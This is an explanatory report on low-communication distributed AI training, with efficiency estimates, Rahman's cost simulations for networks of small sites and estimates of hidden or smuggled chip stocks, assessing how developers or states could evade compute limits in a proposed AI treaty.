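*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes a training system. It starts with an example of three clusters training a 100-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second connections. If the clusters exchange uncompressed updates every 500 steps, each exchange takes 1.18 hours, while the 500 steps take about eight minutes. The system splits the model between machines by layer, compresses the updates and continues training during each exchange, so the merged update arrives a full round late.

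Qi and colleagues report that the system trained a 107-billion-parameter model 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same kind of connection, with little effect on how well the model learned. A team can measure both speed and learning in a short test, without training a model to completion.

Other evidence suggests that the DiLoCoX-107B run was a test. In December 2025, Epoch AI listed INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis as the largest decentralised pretraining runs so far, and did not include DiLoCoX-107B. 0G Labs dates the training to July 2025, but Qi and colleagues had published their results in June. The company called the research peer-reviewed but cited only a preprint server, which does not carry out peer review. It also announced that it had begun retraining the model in public, and promised to release the parameters and test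 scores when that run finished.

DiLoCoX-107B seems to have been a systems test on a very large model. It may have the most parameters of any public multi-site run, but Covenant-72B has a much stronger claim to be the largest completed run.

### Training across company data centres

The largest AI companies have trained models across several sites using far more compute than any of these startups. Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 show that a frontier model can be trained across more than one building. These runs are weak evidence about hidden networks, because the companies had large data centres and could afford fast private connections between them.

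Companies are now building networks specifically for multi-site training. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* describes Virgo, a network that Google introduced in 2026 for work that exceeds the space and power of one data centre. Google intends to operate a whole campus as a single system. Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites over longer distances. Researchers from Ohio State University explained at a supercomputing conference in 2026 that training at this scale requires much more than faster connections, partly because long distances add delay.

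This delay matters much less if the sites rarely communicate, as in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions.

In November 2026 Core Automation, an AI company, reported a training run across two sites about 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. A signal takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre. This is a serious delay for chips that exchange data many times a second, but it matters little when sites exchange updates every few minutes.

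Core Automation reported these results itself. The link was also 250 times as fast as those in Rahman's treaty-evasion scenario, and a two-site run avoids the problems of merging many replicas.

### Long distances and small sites

A developer who wanted to evade a treaty would have to train across small sites that are far apart. The public runs provide good evidence that training can work across long distances, but much less evidence about training a large model on many small sites.

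The nodes in the two best-documented runs were close to the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. An INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s, half the limit, although nodes in the same building might have counted together. Even the smallest Covenant-72B nodes were slightly over the limit and would have had to be declared, because they used B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s.

Some of the runs were also too small to need a network. At 40 percent of peak speed, one undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could match the training compute of Pluralis-8B in about 47 days and of INTELLECT-1 in about 110 days. Consilience 40B would take around 17 months, and Covenant-72B about two years and five months. Of the four, only Covenant-72B would take longer than the two years that Rahman considers useful under a treaty.

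Covenant-72B is the most relevant precedent for a treaty with a low compute limit. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, about twice what Covenant-72B used. A developer with a similar network could reach that limit in about six months, or in three months with twice as many nodes if the larger network were equally efficient.

Frontier models take far more compute to train. Llama 3.1-405B used 80 times as much as Covenant-72B. To match that in three months, a developer would need either about 17 sites, each with 80 times the hardware of a Covenant-72B site and far above the cluster threshold, or more than 1,300 sites like Covenant-72B's. The second figure unrealistically assumes that adding sites does not reduce efficiency.

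*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which hundreds of nodes worked together, but they generated answers for reinforcement learning and did not have to merge hundreds of separately trained replicas.

No public run has trained a frontier-scale model on hundreds of small sites. In simulating such networks, Rahman usually assumes that performance gets worse beyond the scale of past experiments. Covenant-72B provided the most recent check on these assumptions. Rahman's original assumption that sites could compress their updates 16-fold was too pessimistic. Covenant AI achieved 146-fold compression with little apparent loss of quality, and Rahman then raised the simulator's figure to 150-fold. Covenant-72B was less useful for checking how efficiency falls with hundreds of replicas, because it never merged more than 20 at once.

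## How efficiency falls as a run is spread over more and smaller sites

Each site that joins a training run adds chips but reduces how much every replica's work contributes to the final model. A developer can make up for this loss by adding more sites if it grows slowly, but if it grows quickly, a hidden network could become very large and expensive and still train only a mediocre model.

### What each extra replica costs

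Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's results depend on model size and the number of replicas. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight replicas that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter in total, however many replicas shared the text. The team searched for the best settings for each combination of model size and replica count, and also for data parallelism, which the original DiLoCo experiments had left untuned.

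The table gives the loss of the DiLoCo models relative to data parallelism. A positive figure means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

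These differences look tiny, but it takes a lot of compute to reduce loss even slightly. In the data-parallel runs, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of N:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Loss falls in proportion to C^−0.048, where C is training compute, so doubling the compute reduces loss by only about 3 percent. By this relation, the smallest model with eight replicas used about 2.2 times as much compute as data parallelism would have needed to reach the same loss. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the factor was about 1.25.

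DiLoCo beat data parallelism even with one replica, which has no other replica to exchange updates with. The advantage comes from the outer step, which a developer with a single site could also use. Two DiLoCo replicas beat data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters but did slightly worse than one.

Among the smaller models, the penalty for using several replicas shrank steadily as size increased. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using up to four replicas and settings predicted from the smaller models. With two replicas, both models again beat data parallelism by about 0.2 percent. With four, the penalty calculated from the reported losses was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion, so it had stopped shrinking. Imperfect settings for the larger models may explain this, but it still matters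 because estimates for large hidden networks assume that the penalty keeps shrinking far beyond 10 billion parameters.

The same team varied the interval between exchanges from one step to 300. Exchanging after every step gave the worst results. Among the longer intervals, loss rose as the interval grew, though less steeply for larger models. The team also trained some models on four and 16 times the usual amount of text, with up to four replicas, and the methods' relative performance was much the same.

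Replicas waste compute for at least two reasons. First, they drift apart between exchanges, so their average change points in a different direction from the update that closely coordinated training would make, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). Second, when more replicas share a batch, each calculates its gradients from less text, which makes the gradients noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified form of DiLoCo and finds that several replicas produce more noise than one with the same total batch.

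A developer can reduce the noise by using a larger batch, but only up to a point. According to a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, eight times as many replicas work best with a total batch only twice as large, so each replica gets a quarter as much text per step.

### From eight replicas to thousands

Epoch AI used these results to estimate the cost of much larger networks. It calculated that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. "Naively", it added, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single site. The second figure follows from the first if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5:

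cost = K^(log 1.5 ÷ log 8) = K^0.195

10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

Here K is the number of nodes, each with its own replica. By this rule, each doubling of the number of nodes requires about 14 percent more compute, whether from one node to two or from 5,000 to 10,000.

In the experiments, though, each doubling of the number of replicas raised loss by more than the one before. At 2.4 billion parameters, loss rose by 0.26 percent from one replica to two, 0.39 percent from two to four, and 0.81 percent from four to eight. *LACCO* (2026) extends the comparison to 16 replicas with a 134-million-parameter model. DiLoCo's loss rose by 0.7 percent from two replicas to four, 2.3 percent from four to eight, and 3.8 percent from eight to 16. Those tests kept the other settings fixed as replicas were added, which probably exaggerates the increase.

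Charles and colleagues also tried four formulas for the combined effect of model size and replicas. The simplest, which like Epoch AI's rule applies the same penalty for every doubling of replicas, was the least accurate at predicting results that the team had held back. All four came within about half a percent of those results on average, so they hardly differ within the tested range, though their predictions could differ greatly at 1,000 replicas.

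Several groups worked on reducing the efficiency penalty in 2026. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes two modified versions of DiLoCo. MuLoCo uses a different optimiser for the inner steps, while IsoLoCo evens out the averaged update across directions before the outer step.

Another approach changes which replicas communicate with each other. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) introduced GASLoC, in which each replica exchanges its parameters with one or two randomly chosen peers per round. With 30 steps between exchanges, GASLoC came close to DiLoCo without averaging all the replicas together. A replica on a slow connection can take fewer steps than the others so that they don't have to wait for it.

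*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method for larger numbers of replicas. Each replica contacts half of the others but sends only about 3 percent of its parameters, chosen by top-k with error feedback. It sends the parameters' new values instead of the changes, because the replicas are never identical and a change calculated for one may not suit another. It contacts different replicas each time, so information still spreads through the whole network.

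With a 134-million-parameter model, data parallelism reached a loss of 3.17. SPICE's loss rose from 3.19 with eight replicas to 3.23 with 128, and the loss of GASLoC with two peers rose from 3.19 to 3.37. By the same rough conversion as before, SPICE with 128 replicas would need about 1.5 times as much compute as data parallelism, and GASLoC about 3.6 times as much.

But SPICE's penalty seems to grow with model size. With 32 replicas, its loss was 0.9 percent higher than data parallelism's for the 134-million-parameter model and 2.7 percent higher for a 551-million-parameter one. Cagnasso and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and nearly matched data parallelism, but only with eight replicas.

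SPICE also needs far more communication than DiLoCo, because the replicas exchange values after every step. With 128 replicas, each one sends about 3 percent of the model to 64 others, or about two complete models' worth of values per step. That is about a thousand times DiLoCo's average per step when its replicas exchange values every 500 steps. The quality tests also used simulated replicas instead of 128 separate machines. SPICE is good evidence that many replicas can train a model successfully, but it is of little use to small sites with ordinary connections, which cannot send that much data.

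### How Rahman's simulator works

The simulator that MIRI first described in April 2026 combines findings like these into an estimate for a whole network. Rahman starts with the number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency, η (eta). The result is the local-equivalent compute, which is what a single site would need to match the run:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

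η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each of the four factors is a number between 0 and 1 and represents one kind of waste.

The first, η_H, is for the interval between exchanges. If replicas exchange updates every H steps, then

η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H

where α is a coefficient that gets smaller as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9 percent of the compute.

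The second factor, η_comp, is for compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.

Most of the waste comes from η_rep, the penalty for merging many replicas. Rahman pictures two replicas descending parallel valleys. Each has made progress, but their average may lie on top of the hill between them. In the simulated networks, η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Rahman follows Charles and colleagues in assuming that the penalty is smaller for larger models.

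The last factor, η_act, applies only when several nodes share one replica. It accounts for the efficiency lost from compressing activations and from nodes in the chain sitting idle.

A further correction deals with the size of the model. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between parameters and tokens, often called Chinchilla-optimal after the DeepMind model that made it well known. A small node has too little memory for a large model, so a network of such nodes has to spend additional compute on showing a small model more and more text. Each extra token then teaches the model less. Rahman multiplies by a second number, χ (chi), to allow for this:

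quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

This is the compute that a single site would need to produce an equally good model if it chose the size well.

The smallest network in Rahman's results shows how the calculation works. It has two nodes of 16 H100s each, which train for 740 days, the limit that Rahman derives for a useful run under a treaty. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs at most 1,980 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed:

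32 × 1,980 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second

2.5 × 10^16 × 740 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

1.6 × 10^24 × 0.80 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The efficiency of 0.80 means a fifth of the work is wasted. The size correction is only 2 percent, because the model is close to the right size for this much compute. The network therefore exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

One of these nodes working alone would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in the same time, which is four-fifths of the limit, so this violation hardly depends on low-communication training.

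### What it would cost to exceed each threshold

For each of several levels of local-equivalent compute, Rahman searched for the cheapest network that could reach it in 740 days. No node exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, and the nodes communicate at 100 megabits per second. The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but not buildings, electricity or staff. The column for operations performed is the local-equivalent compute divided by the efficiency.

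| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Efficiency (η) | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI ban, 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
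| GPT-4 (estimated) | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (estimated) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.42 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| California threshold, 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Between the first row and the last, local-equivalent compute grows about 80-fold and the price about 2,400-fold. A wealthy individual could pay for the first network, while the last would strain most companies and many governments, so the two pose very different problems for an enforcement agency.

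The two largest networks have higher efficiencies than the 625-node network because their replicas exchange updates every three steps instead of every 19, and so drift apart less. More frequent exchanges over a slow connection also leave the chips idle for longer, but this idle time does not count against efficiency. The 4,706-node network has more than seven times the computing speed of the 625-node network but performs about the same number of operations.

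The cost also depends heavily on connection speed. Rahman's simulator estimates that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $13 million instead of $31 million at 1 gigabit per second, and $119 million at 30 megabits per second. A single site could do the same work for about a third of the $31 million.

Rahman's prices are for matching a single-site run of a given size. Run thresholds instead count all the operations used to train a model, including wasted ones, so a network can cross one sooner than the table suggests. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 13 nodes would perform 10^25 operations in 740 days for little more than $10 million. The 625-node network would pass California's threshold of 10^26 for $441 million, compared with the $3.8 billion that Rahman gives.

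### The gap between crossing a threshold and matching the frontier

Model quality improves far more slowly than total FLOP grows. The 625-node network performs 2.5 × 10^26 operations to match a single-site run of 3.8 × 10^25. Correcting for model size lowers the single-site equivalent to 1.2 × 10^25, about a twentieth of the operations performed.

The largest network does little better. It reaches 10^26 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, but its model has only 180 billion parameters and is trained on a vast amount of text for its size. The quality-adjusted figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-5, released in 2025, is estimated to have used three times as much. Under the assumptions of the two-node example, about 415 H100s at one site could do 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 740 days, while the hidden network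 would need about 75,000.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because Rahman chose the cheapest way to reach each level of local-equivalent compute. A developer who wanted the best model would probably choose differently. A model trained today would also benefit from better methods than GPT-4 had. Rahman argues that the quality adjustment penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily, since developers often prefer a smaller model that costs less to run. But the largest network's model is far more than moderately overtrained, at 51 times the ideal amount of text. The developer could improve the model with reinforcement learning, but so could a competitor with a single site.

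Rahman concludes that distributed training networks can exceed every compute threshold and can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The simulator's results support the first claim, but not the second at the node sizes and connection speeds in the table.

Even after the quality adjustment, the 34-node network reaches 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than six times the limit in the MIRI draft, and enough to undermine a treaty with a limit that low.

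### How firm the estimates are

Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated networks have up to 250 times as many replicas and train models 10 to 300 times as large. Rahman is confident that networks can cross the thresholds but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's rule shows roughly how much the efficiency estimate depends on the extrapolation method. The table compares the share of compute that counts as useful under each method.

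| Nodes | Epoch AI's rule | Rahman's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 625 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Rahman's figures also include the penalties for compression and for the interval between exchanges, but these account for only about 7 percentage points of the loss at 625 nodes. Most of the difference comes from the penalty for merging replicas. If Epoch AI's rule were right, about 290 nodes, rather than 625, could match the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, and the hardware would cost around $200 million.

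The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is small for such a long extrapolation, but their closeness is little reason for confidence. Both draw on the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so they could share the same error. If each doubling of the network lowers efficiency by more than the last, even Rahman's figures could be too optimistic. They could be too pessimistic if large models tolerate many replicas better than small ones do, or if a method like SPICE can be made to work with little communication.

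The correction for model size is also uncertain. It relies on a formula fitted to models with at most 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and Rahman says the error could be in either direction. For replicas split across nodes, the result also depends on how much compressing activations degrades training. With conservative assumptions and eight nodes per replica, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node network falls by 49 percent.

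None of this matters much for the two-node network, because two replicas are well within the range that researchers have tested, and the network would still reach 10^24 FLOP at an efficiency of 0.62 instead of 0.80. The estimate for 34 nodes is a modest extrapolation, and those for hundreds or thousands of nodes are educated guesses.

Some of Rahman's other assumptions favour the developer, such as an unlimited supply of good text. By the formula C = 6ND, the two-node run needs about 3 trillion tokens, which are easy to find, since DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion. The 34-node run needs 28 trillion and the largest about 235 trillion. Rahman mentions "tens of trillions" of unique tokens at the top of the range and acknowledges that this is already more than developers have collected from the open web. A developer who ran out would have to repeat text, and the model would learn less from it each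 time.

Another favourable assumption is that the run continues for two years without interruption. The networks in the cost table are only just large enough to reach their targets in 740 days, so Rahman's claim that six months would be enough can't be true of them. In six months, the two-node network would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the MIRI limit. Judging by the efficiencies in the table, reaching 10^24 FLOP in six months would take roughly ten nodes and $8 million, which is still affordable but means keeping five times as many sites secret.

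Finally, the simulator assumes that every node finishes its work on time. Rahman points out that existing methods can cope with late or missing updates, and Decoupled DiLoCo supports this, but technicians would still have to visit sites to repair failed hardware. Meta had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, the two-node network would have about 11 failures in two years, while the 4,706-node network would have about 36 every day, spread over thousands of sites.

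## How much computing power could be gathered outside declared sites

Rahman's simulator assumes the developer can buy as many chips as the network needs. That is a safe assumption for the smallest network, with 32 H100s, but much less safe for the largest, with about 75,000. Volunteers, companies and governments would face different limits.

To compare them, it helps to know what a given number of chips can do. With 8-bit numbers and at 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 performs:

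1,980 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP per day

In 100 days, about 146 H100s at a single site could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 14,600 could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A network of small sites would need more H100s because it wastes some of its computation.

### Volunteer networks

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute behind the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. The largest of them, such as xAI's Grok 4, still used about 1,000 times as much compute as any decentralised run. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

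ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which would fit a roughly 2,000-fold gap. On that estimate, they would do so between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

The time needed to catch up depends heavily on the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold increase took a full five years, the rate was 14-fold a year instead of 20, and catching up would take 6.6 years. Recent growth looks slower still. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and finished about 16 months later, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year. At that pace the gap would not close at all, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

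The hardware behind these runs is also modest. Epoch AI put the speed of the largest active network, the one training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about a three-hundredth of what a frontier data centre can achieve. But the finished run averaged far less over its three months:

4.8 × 10^23 ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second

With 8-bit numbers, five clusters of 16 H100s could do that much work.

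To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pooled computers from many owners. The largest volunteer project so far is Folding@home, whose members lend their machines for simulations of how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, a network that fast would perform:

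2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Over 100 days, the computing power that volunteers have given to protein simulations would roughly match what GPT-4's training took. This comparison is generous, because it assumes that volunteers keep up their peak speed throughout and that the network wastes nothing. Protein simulations also divide into separate jobs much more easily than training one model does. By Epoch AI's rule for merging replicas, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single site for the same result. That would leave the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far behind the frontier but more than three times the MIRI limit.

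A comparison with Bitcoin gives a much higher estimate. People worldwide are paid to run machines for its network, and Epoch AI values this equipment at about $30 billion. That sum could buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. Bitcoin machines cannot train language models, so the comparison shows only how much people might invest in a shared network that rewards them, as Covenant AI's does. The money would also buy much less training if contributors spent it on small sites with ordinary internet connections. In Rahman's simulation, $3.8 billion of hardware achieves the equivalent of only 10^26 FLOP.

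From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large. With longer runs, they could then train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expected this to allow another three to six years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year the networks would run out of room sooner:

ln 50 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 1.3 years

ln 5,000 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 2.8 years

If frontier training runs continued on their current trend, they would grow nearly 100-fold in 2.8 years. Even the most successful decentralised network would then still be about 20 times behind, so Epoch AI does not expect decentralised projects to catch up this decade.

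Volunteer training projects could still be a problem for a treaty with a low compute limit. The authorities would know about any project that recruited openly, but they might not be able to stop it in every country. These projects often publish their models. If one exceeded the limit and released its model, anyone could copy it, including governments that had kept to the treaty.

### Companies with several large sites

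The largest AI companies already have enough chips, and spread them out to get enough electricity. For its 10-gigawatt plan with 23 sites, Epoch AI looked for gas power plants that stand idle most of the year. The largest plant, in Maryland, has about 800 megawatts to spare and generates only 2 percent of what it could. A data centre beside each plant could use the spare power.

The sites would hold about 51,000 server racks with 3.7 million chips. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4 took. They would exchange gradients after every batch, so each exchange has to be very short. Epoch AI expected a model of this size to learn best from batches of about 1.1 billion tokens:

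2,000 × 10^12 tokens ÷ (1.1 × 10^9 tokens per batch) ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

If gradient exchanges are to add no more than 5 percent to the training time, each can last about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and sending the gradients over a 6-petabit connection takes about 190 milliseconds more. The run would therefore take at most 105 days instead of 100. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

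Companies also have trouble getting permission to draw so much power in one place. Epoch AI reports that American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts, and that electricity companies hesitate to build for one large customer that might go bankrupt. NVIDIA has already tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. As more companies train across several sites, investigators will be less able to treat the practice as a sign of evasion.

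None of this helps a company to hide. The smallest of the 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks:

1,530 × 3.6 × 10^17 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 278,000 H100-equivalents

That is more than 17,000 times the MIRI draft's cluster threshold. In a note to the plan, Epoch AI says that spreading a run over more than 1,000 very small data centres would have few benefits other than concealment.

Training could exceed a compute limit even at large, visible sites if inspectors judged each site separately. Suppose a treaty allowed 10^26 FLOP per site. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes, the smallest of the 23 sites would reach this limit in about a week. If all 23 trained the same model and each stopped just below the limit, the total would be nearly 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, over four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

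A limit per model would cover training split across several sites, but only if inspectors could tell which sites were working on the same model. Cables carrying 6 petabits per second between sites would make that obvious. Sites that exchange compressed updates every half hour could use the connections they already have for other business, so their links might not reveal the shared work. Even if inspectors found every large site, the treaty would still need a rule for adding the sites' work together.

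Companies outside the frontier also own chips, but Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz believe governments need to watch only about a dozen owners, Transformer reported. Ownership figures support this view for frontier training runs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

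The remaining 29 percent still came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that, or 58,000, could perform 10^26 FLOP in 25 days if gathered at a single site. This remaining computing power is growing, even though its share of the world's total is falling, because that total tripled in 2025.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which rents nearly all its hardware, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was running worldwide, so a regulator who watched only those five would miss more than half of the chips. Smaller developers, video generators, biology and robotics projects, and social media recommendation systems probably used much of the rest.

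### Governments and the world's stock of chips

A government can draw on chips that its companies, universities and armed forces already have. The number it could hide depends on how many exist and how well anyone has counted them.

Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. It now estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year and that roughly 16 million of those were in operation. A Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives 2.6-fold growth between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The total was about 12 million in the second quarter of 2025, so the world had around 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

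These are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives an uncertainty range that spans a factor of about two for most chips. The count includes chips that are not yet installed or have been retired, and leaves out smaller manufacturers.

The uncertainty is large compared with the amounts that matter for a treaty. One percent of the mid-2026 stock is 310,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as Rahman's largest network needs. Inspectors who compared declared chips with an estimate like Epoch AI's could not tell whether that 1 percent was missing. Manufacturers know exactly what they have sold, and a treaty could require them to hand over their records. But those records show who bought each chip, and the buyer may no longer have it.

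Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China would therefore have as much reason to doubt American declarations as the United States would have to doubt Chinese ones. If the American share of the mid-2026 stock was also 72 percent, 1 percent of the chips in the United States would be more than 220,000 H100-equivalents.

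China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls. That exclusion probably explains much of the difference.

### Smuggled chips

Three groups have estimated how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The table gives their estimates in H100-equivalents, as reported in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

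| Estimate by | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's final figure combines two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

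The least certain number in this calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The other two estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its method for the Chinese market from CNAS.

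Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are harder to dismiss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

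Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. At a single site, that much hardware could perform 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. Selling them is legal within China, and traders advertise them openly. If China joined a treaty, it could find and declare them, but it would struggle to prove to the United States that it had declared them all, because no one has a list of what arrived. American officials could reasonably suspect that a few percent remained undeclared, which would be enough for a serious violation.

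To hide all 660,000 chips in clusters of 16, a government would need more than 41,000 sites, too many for anyone to keep secret for long. The number of sites it could keep secret would therefore limit its hidden computing power long before its supply of chips did.

It would also have little reason to keep each site so small if it could refuse inspections. The 16-chip limit is there for owners whose buildings inspectors may enter. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that states may have many AI chips in secret military data centres and may refuse to include them in any count. Suppose that a state kept 1,000 H100s at each of ten such places, a size that Scher and colleagues are not sure intelligence services could find:

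10,000 × 6.8 × 10^19 × 100 days ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute to match one site, according to Epoch AI's rule for merging replicas. They would still complete the equivalent of more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP of single-site training in little more than three months, slightly more than Llama 3.1-405B used. Rahman's networks of tiny sites need 625 locations and two years to reach almost the same amount. For a state, a few medium-sized sites that inspectors cannot enter would be more practical than hundreds of small ones. Low-communication training makes this easier because the sites would not need special cables between them.

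### Stockpiling before a treaty begins

Barnett also warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban might buy chips in advance and keep them out of the count, but he does not estimate how many. Epoch AI's totals imply that manufacturers sold chips worth about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A government that diverted 1 percent of those sales would have about 40,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as Rahman's largest network.

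A dishonest government would also have plenty of warning. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to bring their chips to declared sites, and negotiations would probably have lasted much longer. MIRI recommends a gradual approach in which countries first track their own chips. This would give a dishonest government more time to hoard chips, but fewer chips that it could hoard unnoticed. How many it could hide depends largely on whether tracking begins before governments expect a ban.

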